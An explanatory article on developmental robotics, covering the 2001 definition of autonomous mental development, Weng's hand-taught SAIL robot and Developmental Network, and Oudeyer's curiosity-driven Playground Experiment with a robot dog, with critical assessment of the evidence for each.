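# Developmental robotics and autonomous mental development as an alternative to training on fixed datasets

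## What developmental robotics proposes

Developmental robotics draws on ideas from child development to study how robots can acquire skills cumulatively through their own experience. A robot starts with a body and a learning program, and is meant to develop its abilities over a long period of acting in the world, partly alone and partly with human teachers. The engineer does not fix the tasks in advance. The field took its present shape around 2000, and its founders presented it as an alternative to the way most engineers built learning machines.

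The usual method is static training, which fits a model to a dataset that was collected beforehand and does not depend on what the model does. Suppose an engineer wants a program that tells cats from dogs. People gather ten thousand photographs and label each one "cat" or "dog". The engineer sets aside two thousand for testing and trains the model on the other eight thousand. For each training photograph, the model outputs a guess, and a procedure compares it with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the numbers are fixed, and the engineer runs the model on the test photographs and reports the share it labels correctly. The model's guesses never affect which photograph comes next, and the model learns nothing more once people start to use it.

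### The 2001 definition

*Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, the founding text of this alternative, is a two-page article published in *Science* on 26 January 2001 by Weng, McClelland and five colleagues, a group drawn from computer science, psychology, neuroscience and speech science. It defines autonomous mental development as a process in which an embodied system, natural or artificial, develops mental capabilities through real-time interaction with its environment. The system uses its own sensors and effectors (the parts with which it acts, such as arms or wheels) under the control of a developmental program. An animal's genes carry this program, while a robot's is written by an engineer who does not know which tasks the robot will later learn. The robot runs the program from its "birth". The definition allows human supervision, so people may show the robot things,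 encourage it and discourage it, but they do not write a new program for each new task.

The article set two recipes against each other.

| Step | Manual development | Autonomous development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start with a task that the engineer understands | Design a body for the conditions in which the robot will work, such as land or water |
| 2 | Design a representation for that task | Design a developmental program |
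| 3 | Program the task, using the representation | Start the program at the robot's "birth" |
| 4 | Run the program on the machine | "Raise" the robot by interacting with it in real time |

A representation is the form in which a program stores the relevant information about its task. Weng and colleagues put machine learning in the left-hand column because the data only adjusted the parameters of a representation that an engineer had already designed. They described such machines as "spoon-fed" with human-edited sensory data.

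Their article also listed five properties that a developmental program has and a traditional one lacks. The program is not specific to a task, and the programmer does not know its tasks when writing it. It generates its own representation of a task that the programmer did not foresee. It learns online, meaning while it acts, as animals do. Its learning is open-ended, with simpler skills preparing it for harder ones, so a robot that has not learned to hold a pen will not learn to write.

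The third of these is the most dated. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023), a review of machines modelled on theories of child development, cites research that found units inside artificial neural networks corresponding to features and concepts drawn from the input. So networks trained on stored data do form representations that no engineer designed. The columns still differ mainly in whether the system learns while acting and whether it learns without a final task.

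Weng and colleagues had two reasons to expect the developmental approach to work. First, when experimenters route the optic nerves of a young ferret into its auditory pathway, the auditory cortex gradually takes on a representation normally found in visual cortex, and the animal learns visual tasks with it. They took this as a sign that general developmental principles govern the cortex, whichever sense feeds it. Second, they argued that these principles are simpler than the world that produces the sensory signal. The light falling on one pixel of a camera depends on the lighting, the shape and surface of the object, the viewing angle and the camera itself. A programmer who works task by task has to study all of these, while a developmental program only has to pick up the main statistical regularities of the signal. This is a good argument against programming vision by hand but a much weaker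 one against training on fixed datasets, since a general learning method can pick up the same regularities from stored images. In 2001 the working evidence consisted of early prototypes, including SAIL, a robot that people taught by hand, and Darwin V, which learned through contact with physical objects to recognise them wherever they appeared in its view.

Two common machine learning methods, reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning, can be used on either side of this contrast. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The system's own actions usually produce the data, although engineers can also apply the method to a log of old trials. Self-supervised learning trains a model to predict one part of its data from another, such as the next frame of a video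 from the frames before it, so nobody has to write labels. It is static when it runs on a stored collection of videos, but not when it runs on the camera stream of a robot whose movements determine what the camera records next. Developmental roboticists use both methods. But a robot that learns to open one kind of door, using a reward that an engineer wrote for that task, still belongs on the left-hand side of the table.

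### Four ideas taken from infancy

The first idea is embodiment. *Developmental robotics* (Lungarella, Metta and colleagues, 2003), the field's first large survey, defines it as the claim that a body which mediates perception and affects behaviour plays an integral part in the emergence of cognition. Attaching a camera and an arm to a computer does not meet this definition. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats embodiment as a family of claims, all of which require that the body and its history of interaction materially organise the ability in question.

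Sitting up is a good example. A baby who can sit without support has both arms free to pick things up and turn them over, and this seems related to how the baby sees. *Play, attention, and learning* describes a test of whether infants perceive an object as solid. Researchers show infants the front of the object rocking a few degrees from side to side until they are used to it, then test what they expect of the back. *The Relationship between Sitting and the Use of Symmetry As a Cue* reports a finding by Soska and colleagues that infants who spent more time looking at objects while handling them did better at this kind of perception, even with quite different objects. This is a correlation, and babies who handle things more may simply be more advanced in general. Held and Hein's 1963 experiment, which *Physical AI* cites, comes closer to showing a cause. It separated receiving visual stimulation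 from causing it, and its results support the idea that causing it plays a role in development.

Skills also build on one another. At about two months, an infant's arm movements become better coordinated as head control improves, and from about four months, trunk control provides a stable base for reaching, according to the review *Object Exploration and Manipulation in Infants at Typical vs. Elevated Likelihood*. Reaching then lets infants grasp and explore objects. The order matters for a robot designer because each step changes what the learner can experience next. Researchers disagree about how orderly the sequence is. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described well-defined stages, whereas the psychologists Esther Thelen (a co-author of the 2001 paper) and Linda Smith found development messy and fluid, with spurts and regressions. Lungarella and colleagues report both views and draw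 from them the modest point that later structures reuse earlier, less efficient ones.

Infants set themselves goals, too. In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) laid 16 babies aged three to four months under a mobile, without giving them a task. Ribbons connected one of each baby's feet to the mobile through a sensor and a motor, so that kicking made it turn. The tethered foot travelled an average of 6.4 metres in the first minute and 10.1 metres in each baby's most active minute. After the experimenters untied the ribbons and the mobile stood still, the foot kept moving at 10.3 metres a minute. Sloan and colleagues interpret this later kicking as an attempt to recover a lost connection. They question the older explanation, that the sight of the moving mobile rewards kicking, because the babies had moved their feet 34% less when an experimenter set the mobile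 turning. The continued kicking alone would not settle the question, since a rewarded habit also takes time to fade, but the two findings together make a fair case that the babies were interested in their own effect on the mobile. Not all of them discovered this effect quickly. One baby's activity jumped after about a minute and a half, while another was still exploring after six minutes.

For a robot, the counterpart is intrinsic motivation, a reward the learner generates for itself without an outside task. It is not obvious what that reward should be. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* points out that a child who attended only to the most surprising events could get stuck on random, unlearnable things, such as the pattern of raindrops. Infants appear to avoid this. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed sequences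 of events to seven- and eight-month-old babies, who were most likely to look away when a sequence was either very predictable or very unpredictable. A reward for learning progress, the rate at which a learner's errors are falling, would steer a robot away from both extremes.

The last idea is social teaching. Between six and twelve months, infants lose much of their ability to tell apart the sounds of foreign languages. Kuhl and colleagues, in *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (2003), tested what could reverse this decline. Some nine-month-old American babies spent time with a native Mandarin speaker who played with them and read to them, while others saw the speaker on film or heard the voice through headphones, as *The Developing Social Brain* describes. The babies with the live speaker learned to distinguish the Mandarin sounds, but those who got the same material from a DVD or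 an audiotape did not, the University of Washington reported. This result doesn't show which of the many differences between a live speaker and a recording matters. A second experiment, described in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, isolates one difference, whether the speech depends on what the baby does. When mothers answered their nine-month-olds' babbling, the babies took up patterns of the mothers' speech. They did not when the replies came from recordings out of time with the babbling. A static dataset, like a recording, does not depend on what the learner does. That dependence mattered for these infants, but the experiments don't show whether it matters for a machine.

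### From the child machine to a journal

Turing (1950) made this proposal before the field existed. He suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to simulate an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. He expected to try one child machine after another and keep the better ones, a kind of evolution sped up by the experimenter's judgement. He proposed teaching with reward and punishment signals, but noted that a teacher with no other channel can convey no more information than the number of signals given. Unlike his successors, he thought we need not be too concerned about the machine's legs and eyes, because Helen Keller's education showed that two-way communication was enough.

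Piaget supplied the account of how a child's knowledge grows. As Johnston summarises his theory, this knowledge consists of schemas, which are repeatable patterns of action that begin as reflexes. The child fits new experience into existing schemas (assimilation) and changes them or makes new ones when the experience does not fit (accommodation). The emphasis on the body came later, from researchers in the 1980s and 1990s who were dissatisfied with the view of the mind as a computer program manipulating symbols.

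These lines of research came together around the turn of the century. Michigan State University held a workshop on development and learning in April 2000. In 2001, the year of the *Science* article, Asada, MacDorman and colleagues proposed in *Cognitive developmental robotics as a new paradigm* to build an intelligent robot's cognition in a physical body and so study how it might develop. Other researchers used the term epigenetic robotics and put more emphasis on cognitive and social development than on motor skills and the growth of the body. The names overlap so much that Johnston treats them as synonyms. Two annual conferences, one on development and learning and one on epigenetic robotics, merged in 2011. The engineers' association IEEE formed a technical committee in 2004 and launched a journal in May 2009. Zhang (2009), its first editor, introduced it in *Autonomous Mental Development*.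 The journal changed its title to *Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems* in 2016.

### Two aims, two kinds of evidence

From the start the field has had two purposes. Lungarella and colleagues described a "two-pronged" approach in which researchers use robots to test models from the developmental sciences and use knowledge of development to design better robots. Zhang included both purposes in the journal's scope, and Oudeyer's *On the Impact of Robotics in Behavioral and Cognitive Sciences* (2010) discusses what building robots can teach us about animals and people.

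Developmental robotics aims both to explain how children develop and to build useful machines, and a robot can succeed at one without succeeding at the other. A robot meant to explain child development has to behave as children do, including making the same mistakes. Experimenters can also deliberately damage its senses or control system, without ethical objection, to see whether a known disorder follows. An engineer wants to know whether a robot learns more, or more efficiently, than one built by other means, even if no infant ever learned that way. In 1999, Metta and colleagues had a robot refine its own map from sight to reach through experience, without a full prior calibration of its arm. This would be a practical gain even if babies learn to reach quite differently.

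The early literature often measured how closely robots were tied to research on infant development, while hoping to show a better way to build robots. Lungarella and colleagues included in their tables only studies that used physical robots and clearly intended to address a hypothesis from developmental psychology or neuroscience. They left out learning methods for robot control that had no such link. Their tables therefore show connections to infant research but don't compare developmental robotics with other ways of building robots, and they thought it premature to judge the pros and cons of particular work. The rewired ferret has the same limitation, because it is evidence about brains that the 2001 article used to support a claim about machines.

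Researchers have usually tried much less than the full proposal, in which one robot develops under one program from "infancy" to "adulthood". In the studies that *Physical AI* reviews, exploration, skill retention and social teaching typically appear separately and over short periods, whereas a child has all three at once for years. Some researchers no longer want robots to start with so little built in. Ciria and Lara (2026), in *Cognitive Robotics Review*, propose starting a robot with a large pretrained model, much as evolution equips an animal with inborn movements, and letting it develop its own goals from there. The static training would happen before the robot's "birth", followed by development.

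## SAIL and the Developmental Network: teaching a robot by hand

When the *Science* article appeared in 2001, its first author, Juyang Weng of Michigan State University, already had a robot of the kind it described. SAIL (Self-organizing, Autonomous, Incremental Learner) was human-sized and had a base adapted from a wheelchair. Weng and Hwang write in *From Neural Networks to the Brain* that it had a neck that turned, an arm with six joints and two colour cameras for eyes, each on a motorised mount. Four pressure sensors on the torso measured how hard people pushed it, and 32 touch sensors on the arm, neck, head and bumper let people direct its other movements. It weighed 202 kilograms, according to the specifications from Michigan State's *Embodied Intelligence Laboratory*.

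Technology Review's *Teachable Robots* describes Weng and a graduate student teaching SAIL to drive by walking it through the halls of the university's Engineering Building and pushing sensors on the back of its shoulders. Each push set the speed of the wheel on that side, so a harder push on the left shoulder turned the robot to the right. The program linked the camera images with the wheels' motion at that moment. When nobody pushed, the robot drove itself, using what it had learned so far. *Developmental Robots*, a 2002 workshop paper by Weng and Zhang, compares this kind of teaching to holding a child's hand while the child learns to write.

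Teachers could also let SAIL try something on its own, after which they pressed a "good" or "bad" button on its body. This is reinforcement learning with a person supplying the reward.

### How the regression tree chose an action

Each camera image measured only 30 by 40 pixels. For steering, the program used a three-frame history from both cameras, or 30 × 40 × 2 × 3 = 7,200 numbers. From these it computed a heading and a speed about ten times a second, using incremental hierarchical discriminant regression, a method that builds a tree of stored experience.

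At the top of the tree, the program compares the new input with a few broad groups of earlier inputs and follows the branch for the best match. The next level divides that group more finely, and so on down to a leaf. The leaf holds a few stored examples, called prototypes, each linked to an action. The program finds the closest prototype and carries out its action.

Comparing raw pixels would work badly, because two views of the same corridor may differ mainly in the posters on the wall. So the program also groups the actions, and at each branching point it looks for the combinations of pixels that best separate images with different actions attached. Posters have little to do with steering, so the program learns to give them little weight without being programmed to ignore them.

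When a teacher pushes the robot, the program sends the current images down the tree in the same way. If they closely resemble a stored prototype, it averages them into that prototype. If they differ enough, it adds a new prototype with the teacher's action attached. It then discards the images.

Weng and Hwang chose this design partly to protect old memories. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how each connection weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If such a network learns from one example at a time, later lessons can overwrite earlier ones. In the tree, a new lesson changes only the part it reaches.

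The tree is also fast to search, because the number of steps from top to leaf grows with the logarithm of the amount stored. Weng and Hwang estimated that if the memory grew from 10 million bytes to 100 trillion, their figure for an adult human brain, a search would take only about twice as long, since log 10¹⁴ / log 10⁷ = 14/7 = 2. They admitted that this was not very realistic, and extra senses would require more computation.

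A prototype can hold several possible actions, and the robot picks the one with the highest estimated value. Rewards and punishments from the buttons change these estimates. Teachers had to press the button straight after the action, because the method favours small immediate rewards over large distant ones. A related design by Huang and Weng made early use of intrinsic motivation by also counting novelty as a reward, but gave it less weight than punishment or the "good" button. In SAIL's main experiments, people still supplied the lessons.

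### Corridors, objects and spoken commands

The corridors of the Engineering Building had posters, patterned floors, a glass fire door and reflections that moved as the robot did. SAIL had no sensor for measuring distance. Weng and Zhang report that the teacher began letting it move on its own after four trips but still pushed it by hand at difficult places. One trip was usually enough to teach a straight section, but a corner took about ten.

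After ten laps of the second floor, SAIL could drive the route by itself, with occasional mistakes at five places. All five had wall-height windows, and the light overwhelmed the robot's cameras, which could not adjust their exposure. On the third floor, the teacher used both pushes and the buttons, and gave fewer rewards as the driving improved. In a separate simulation that used only the buttons, the number of presses also fell from lap to lap.

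Weng and Hwang could not measure the steering error on the live robot because nobody knew the exact correct heading at each moment, so they recorded a drive, trained the program on 3,533 labelled pairs of images and tested it on another 3,386. The error was fairly low after one pass through the training images and fell further with more passes. Their main measurement of steering accuracy therefore came from training and testing on a fixed dataset, the method that developmental robotics was meant to replace.

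An earlier program from the same laboratory, SHOSLIF, had already steered a robot through the same building using only cameras. Weng and Zhang say that SHOSLIF was not an incremental learning method. SAIL's driving is good evidence that a person can teach this task live, but not that the task requires live teaching.

The next three tasks took place in a laboratory and built on one another. SAIL had to find an object in view, turn its eyes and arm towards it, and then reach forward. The teacher held up an object and pressed a sensor to turn the eyes and arm together. When the object reached the centre of view, the teacher released the sensor and pressed another to move the arm forward. In the test, a person presented an object that SAIL had seen before and gave no help.

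The robot needed a record of its last movement to do this. Just before the object reaches the centre, the images look almost the same as they do when the eyes should stop. Without information about whether the robot was already turning, the program could not reliably choose between turning and stopping.

Weng and Hwang report that SAIL performed all three tasks effectively with several objects. In a test on recorded data, the program reliably centred the object after three passes through the training sequence. They give no success rate for reaching, and the arm moved towards the object without grasping it. They argue that the later tasks are much harder to learn without the earlier ones. This is plausible, since the arm has to point at the object before it reaches forward, but they describe no trial in which a robot attempted the tasks in a different order.

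In the speech experiment, a trainer spoke a command and used a touch or pressure sensor to produce the matching action. After 15 to 30 minutes with one trainer, SAIL followed commands correctly about 90% of the time. "Hand close" was the weakest at 80%, while several arm and eye commands reached 100%, though the trainer gave each of those commands only ten times. The teachers then used speech for further lessons, telling the robot to turn left instead of pushing it. SAIL also learned to carry out a series of simple arm movements on a single new command. Weng's 2003 article *Autonomous Mental Development* gives the example of drawing separate petals and then a whole flower.

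### What the designers supplied

SAIL's programmers left the tasks out of the program but supplied much else. They chose the image size, how much recent history the program kept and the possible eye movements (left, right and stop). They also wrote a sequence that returned the eyes and arm to their starting positions. In a "prenatal" stage, they trained a separate tree offline, which gave SAIL its tendency to follow moving objects with its eyes. This static training before "birth" was much like the arrangement Ciria and Lara proposed in 2026 with larger models. After "birth", people chose the lessons and their order.

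SAIL's successor, Dav, had a more capable body with a torso, arms and hands. Weng and Zhang counted 43 independent directions of movement in Dav, while the laboratory's page lists 13 for SAIL. The new robot learned to avoid people and stationary obstacles using a laser that measured distance. The designers shortened the teaching by solving part of the problem themselves. They added an attention mechanism that ignored distant objects when there were closer ones.

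Another group independently built Darwin V, the other early prototype, at about the same time. SAIL was meant to lead to useful machines in ordinary human environments, while Darwin V had a purpose closer to neuroscience, which was to show with a concrete example how a device's behaviour and surroundings shape the connections in its neural circuits. Darwin V could get rewards directly from "sweet" and "bitter" objects, without a person pressing a button.

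### The Developmental Network

Weng's group later replaced the tree with a neural network. Its project history, Michigan State University's *The Developmental Approach to Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, dates this line of work from 2005. The Developmental Network has three areas. X receives signals from the sensors, Z holds actions and other outputs, and Y is the hidden area between them. At each moment, the network computes

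(X(t−1), Y(t−1), Z(t−1)) → (Y(t), Z(t)).

The last sensory input (X), hidden activity (Y) and output (Z) together determine the next hidden activity and output. The world supplies the next X, which depends partly on what the robot has just done. A teacher can set X by showing the robot something and Z by guiding its action, but cannot set Y directly, a restriction Weng calls keeping the "skull" closed.

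Feeding Z back into the network solves the problem SAIL had when centring an object, because the same camera image can then lead to different actions depending on whether Z contains the pattern for "turning left" or "standing still". Z can also hold patterns for the name of an object or the current stage of a task, so it serves as a short-term memory as well as an output.

*Conscious Intelligence Requires Lifelong Autonomous Programming For General Purposes* (Weng, 2020) describes the simplest version of the Developmental Network. Each artificial neuron in Y stores two lists of numbers, or weights, one to compare with X and the other with Z. The network scores how well each neuron's weights match the current input. The neuron with the best score fires, outputting 1, and the others output 0. Larger versions let a few of the best neurons fire together. If even the best match is too poor, the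 network brings in an unused neuron to store the new situation.

Only the neurons that fire change their weights. Weng (2021), in *Post-Selections in AI and How to Avoid Them*, gives the rule as

v ← (1 − 1/a)v + (1/a)r·x.

Here v is the neuron's weight, x is the input and r is the strength of the neuron's response. The firing age, a, is the number of times the neuron has fired, including the current firing. A real neuron has many weights, but one is enough to show how the rule works. Suppose r = 1 and the neuron fires for the inputs 2, 4 and 9.

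| Firing age | Input | Calculation | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 × starting weight + 1 × 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 9 | 5 |

The final weight, 5, is the average of the three inputs. The random starting weight has no effect, because the first update multiplies it by zero. The neuron computes the average without storing earlier inputs, so it can learn while the robot is acting. Neurons that lose the competition keep their weights, which helps preserve old skills. However, experienced neurons adapt slowly, even if the world has changed. On its hundredth firing, a neuron's weight moves only a hundredth of the way towards the new input.

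### What "optimal" means here

Weng claims that the network is optimal in the maximum likelihood sense. A maximum likelihood estimate is the set of parameter values that makes the observed data most probable. If 2, 4 and 9 are noisy readings of one quantity, and the noise follows a bell curve, the maximum likelihood estimate is their average, 5. Weng's theorem extends this idea to the whole network at every moment of its operation.

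The claim depends on three conditions, which fix the learning framework (including the robot's body and whether it learns one step at a time), the robot's training experience, and its computing resources, such as the number of neurons. Weng accepts that a better teacher or environment could produce a better robot. Because the framework is fixed, the theorem does not show that a Developmental Network will beat a different kind of network trained on stored data, which would have to be tested by experiment. The best fit to past experience also does not guarantee the right action in a new situation.

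Weng also claims that, with enough neurons, the network can learn any Turing machine without error. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes them, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, how to move and which state to enter, given the current state and the symbol being read. In the network, Z takes the place of the state and X that of the symbol, so one neuron in Y can store one rule. Weng calls the result an "emergent" Turing machine because it works with patterns from sensors and motors instead of symbols defined by a programmer.

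Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on their tape. Their tables are finite too, so the network can learn them. But this result is mainly about storage. A lookup table could also reproduce every rule a teacher showed it, and the theorem doesn't establish that the network would discover a useful rule by itself.

Having to show everything was also a practical problem. Weng, Zheng and Wu (2022) concede in *Developmental Network Two, Its Optimality, and Emergent Turing Machines* that the first version needed exhaustive teaching, which could take a lot of time and labour. Their second version no longer requires exact matches, and it cuts connections that prove unreliable. For example, a neuron that helps steer along a path may at first respond to both the edge of the path and the shadows across it. The edge is there on every trip while the shadows change,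 so the neuron keeps its connections to the edge and loses the others.

### Experiments with the network

The closest successor to SAIL's corridor test took place on the walkways of the Michigan State campus. A mobile phone took the images and ran the network, and Google's map service supplied the desired direction. The group trained and tested the system at different times of day and tested it on paths it had not learned.

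Weng reports a comparison on this task with a convolutional neural network, a common type of image-processing network, trained by backpropagation. The group trained several from different random starting weights and kept the best one. After 500 passes through the training data, its error was still considerably higher than that of the full Developmental Network, which had reached its lowest error after one pass. The Developmental Network learned faster, but this was only one task, and the inventor's group trained both networks. The full Developmental Network had also been taught to identify what was in the image and where it was, so some of its advantage may have come from this extra teaching.

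In a language experiment, the network learned 1,862 English and French sentences containing 2,338 different words. Each word entered X as a pattern of 12 binary digits, and the teacher set Z to patterns for the language and the meaning so far. A table of every possible combination would have had more than 46 million entries, but the network stored only the 10,202 combinations it encountered. With enough neurons, it made no errors on clean input. When the experimenters added noise, so that the signal made up 60% of the input's power, the network recognised about 98% of the states correctly. These results show efficient and robust recall, but they are weaker evidence that the network understood language, because people had supplied the meanings and a network with room to store every combination it encountered would be expected to make no errors on clean input.

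The maze experiment tested whether the second version could combine skills. Fifteen simulated agents learned seven basic skills, such as avoiding an obstacle or following turn directions from a simulated GPS. The teacher then showed each agent two routes to the same place, with a cost for each, and taught it to compare the costs before setting out. All fifteen agents combined their skills. They also all learned both routes when noise was below 5%, but with more noise some failed, especially on the longer route.

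The agents chose between plans, which SAIL did not do in its four main tasks. But the designers had given the agents separate output areas for actions, skills, routes, the two costs, the result of comparing those costs, and whether to "think" or "speak". Weng and colleagues taught the comparison explicitly. The learning rule was general, but the designers knew the task when they laid out the output areas in Z, which is hard to reconcile with the 2001 definition.

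There is little evidence from beyond the group's own tasks. In a 2012 study by Wagle and Weng on public image datasets, as summarised by Michigan State University, the network matched or outperformed some methods that compare whole images and roughly matched some major methods that compare local parts. The 2016 AIML Contest asked teams to use one learning program for vision, hearing and language, with the same limit on the number of neurons. Teams could choose any program, and all chose the Developmental Network. Weng takes the contest as an independent demonstration that one program can handle different senses and tasks. Outside teams did get the network to run on all three, but the results could not show whether it was better than other kinds of program, because none were entered. The group's publications on SAIL and the Developmental Network report no independent replication of the corridor,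 campus or maze experiments.

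## The Playground Experiment: a robot that seeks learning progress

SAIL's teachers decided what the robot practised and in what order. A robot that has to learn thousands of skills would need somebody to do this for each one, and often to write a separate reward. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, thought this was impractical and that people often misjudge which version of a task is easier for a robot. Working mostly at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, they wrote a program that picks its own activities and uses learning progress as the reward. They named the method Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity and ran it on an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat.

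### The noise problem

Several earlier designs for intrinsic motivation, including Huang and Weng's, rewarded surprise. The robot predicted what each possible action would do to its sensors, estimated how wrong each prediction was likely to be, and chose the action with the largest expected error. This works when the robot can eventually learn to predict everything around it, but in an ordinary room it can get stuck on something it can't learn to predict. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004), an earlier account of the same work, gives the example of a television that shows only "snow". The snow is so hard to predict that a robot looking for errors would sit in front of it for hours. The robot might also keep driving into a wall, because the bounce depends on details of the wall and of its own body that it cannot measure.

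Learning progress avoids this trap. Suppose a robot has three activities, and its average prediction error in each has changed as follows.

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching television snow (noise) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Looking at a blank wall (mastered) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Biting a toy | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A robot that seeks high error picks the television. If it seeks learning progress instead, it picks the toy and stays with it only while the error keeps falling. Once the error levels off, progress drops to zero and the robot switches to another activity.

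The robot also has to compare errors from similar situations. Some earlier programs compared the latest error with the one just before it, whatever the robot had been doing. A robot running such a program would record a fall in error from 0.9 to 0.1 when it turned from the television to the blank wall. That would count as progress of 0.8, far more than the toy offers, although the robot had learned nothing. The 2004 paper describes a robot that gets stuck opening and closing its eyes in front of the television for this reason. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity compares the error when the robot's eyes are closed with the error the last time they were closed, so it measures no progress.

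### How the program chooses an action

In the example, the robot's life is already divided into three activities. The real program has to make this division itself while the robot is acting.

1. The program predicts what an action will do. It takes the current sensor readings and the settings of the action, finds the most similar case in its memory, and predicts the result that followed then.
2. The robot carries out the action, and the program records the squared difference between the predicted readings and the actual ones.
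3. The program stores the case in a region, which is a group of similar situations and actions. At first a single region covers everything. When a region holds more than a set number of cases (50 in the 2004 version), the program splits it in two.
4. For each region, the program works out how far the average error has fallen.
5. The program lists some possible actions, finds the region to which each belongs, and picks the action whose region shows the largest fall. Some of the time (typically 20% in the 2004 version) it acts at random instead, so it goes on collecting data elsewhere.

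The fourth step uses the formula

learning progress = Ē(t − τ) − Ē(t).

Here Ē(t) is the average of the latest errors in the region, and Ē(t − τ) is the same average τ cases earlier. Because t counts only cases from that region, the robot can leave an activity for an hour and resume the comparison when it comes back. Without averaging, a single lucky prediction could look like progress.

To split a region, the program tries cutting it along each variable, such as the angle of the head, and keeps the cut that makes the results within each side most alike. Suppose the robot has bitten four times, twice facing a toy and twice facing away, and its mouth sensor read 1, 1, 0 and 0. A cut by head angle puts the two 1s on one side and the two 0s on the other, so each side has a variance of zero. If a cut by depth of bite left a 1 and a 0 on each side, each side would have a variance of 0.25. The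 program would therefore cut by head angle, then track "biting towards the toy" and "biting elsewhere" separately. SAIL used a similar tree to choose how to steer, but this program also uses its tree to choose what to practise.

### A first test in simulation

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried the program on a simulated two-wheeled robot that shared a room with a toy and had to predict its distance from the toy after each action. The robot could also make sounds. Sounds in one range made the toy move at random, so the distance was unpredictable. Sounds in a second range made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. Sounds in a third range made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot set its wheels, and the robot needed practice to predict it. After about 250 actions of all kinds, the robot concentrated on sounds that made the toy jump to it,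 and later switched to those that made it stand still. It rarely made the sounds that caused random movement.

The group compared this robot with one that acted at random and one that sought high error. Every 100 actions, they froze each learner and measured its errors on a separate set of examples recorded with the stationary toy. In the run they plot, the random robot was ahead at first, because the robot seeking progress was still occupied with the jumping toy. After about 3,000 actions, the robot seeking progress turned to the stationary toy and soon overtook the random robot. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than the random robot and ended with a lower error. It also learned faster than the robot seeking error, which spent its time where it had nothing useful to learn. This comparison is the best-controlled evidence for the method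 in the 2007 article, though the designers had built the room around the distinction that the method exploits.

### The robot dog on the play mat

The AIBO could do more in the physical experiment. It could not walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg to bash something, and crouch to bite in the direction it was facing. The program set five numbers for these movements and received three sensor readings.

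| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pan and tilt | Direction of the head |
| Bash strength and bash angle | Movement of the leg |
| Crouch depth | Movement for biting |
| Object in view | 1 if the camera detects a toy, otherwise 0 |
| Object in mouth | 1 if the robot has bitten something, otherwise 0 |
| Oscillation | 1 if something is swinging in front of the head, otherwise 0 |

One toy on the mat was suitable for biting and another for bashing, and the 2007 article also mentions toys that the robot could only see. The experimenters put black and white tags on the toys to make them easy to detect. At the start, the program had no information about which movements went with which toys, or that turning the head changes what the camera sees. Bashing was the hardest to learn because the sensor for swinging objects was on the robot's head, so the robot had to face the toy while hitting it. It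 would almost never do both by acting at random.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot began with random actions and then spent a period only moving its head. Next it bit in all directions, then bashed in all directions, without aiming at the toys. It then went back to looking, now concentrating on the area around one of the toys. Finally it aimed its bites at the toy for biting, often successfully, and later did the same with bashing and the other toy. Nobody had written a reward for biting or bashing. In a similar run from the 2004 paper, during some periods the robot aimed the right movement at the right toy 30 times as often as a robot acting at random.

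The group repeated the experiment several times with the real AIBO and found similar patterns that differed in detail. Each run took several hours, so they recorded a few thousand of the robot's actions, trained a model to reproduce the results, and ran the program 200 times with the model as a simulated playground. The simulation was possible because the toys came to rest after every action, so the result of one action never depended on the previous one.

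The full order appeared in 34% of the 200 runs. To count, a run had to begin with a period of looking, and both biting and bashing had to appear first without the right target and then with it. Most runs met the second condition. Biting also came before bashing in a large majority, though the full order did not require this. Every run included a period in which the robot repeatedly bit the toy, and 78% included one in which it repeatedly bashed the other. A few runs went quite differently. In one, the robot bashed the right toy before it had concentrated on anything else.

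Oudeyer and colleagues consider 34% high, given how many orders were possible. They do not report the same measures for 200 robots acting at random or seeking error, so the comparison with random action relies on the 2004 paper and the simpler simulation. They also point out a straightforward explanation for the order. Looking involves two numbers, biting three and bashing four, and the robot usually took them up in that order. This supports the claim that the program moves from simple activities to complex ones. But the engineers chose how many numbers each movement needed, and a different set of movements would probably have produced a different order.

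The program also considered only the progress it expected from its next action, so it could not plan to cross a dull part of the room to reach an interesting one. The group acknowledged this limit. And because the program was rewarded for improving its predictions, it practised biting only while the result was hard to predict. A robot can accurately predict what its movements will do and still be unable to find the movement it needs for a particular purpose.

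### From movements to goals

A robot can explore by choosing a result and looking for a movement that produces it, instead of choosing a movement and seeing what happens. This is called goal babbling, which *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) credits to Rolf and colleagues in 2010. Robots have used this kind of exploration to learn to walk in every direction and handle soft objects in several ways.

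Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in an early version of *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, explain the advantage of exploring by setting goals with the example of a wheeled robot and a ball. Most of the movements the robot could make don't touch the ball, so a robot that moves at random spends most of its time relearning that they have no effect on it. A robot with the goal of moving the ball to the right can start from whichever earlier movement came closest and vary it. If the ball rolls left instead, the failed attempt still gives the robot an example to use when it later tries to move the ball left.

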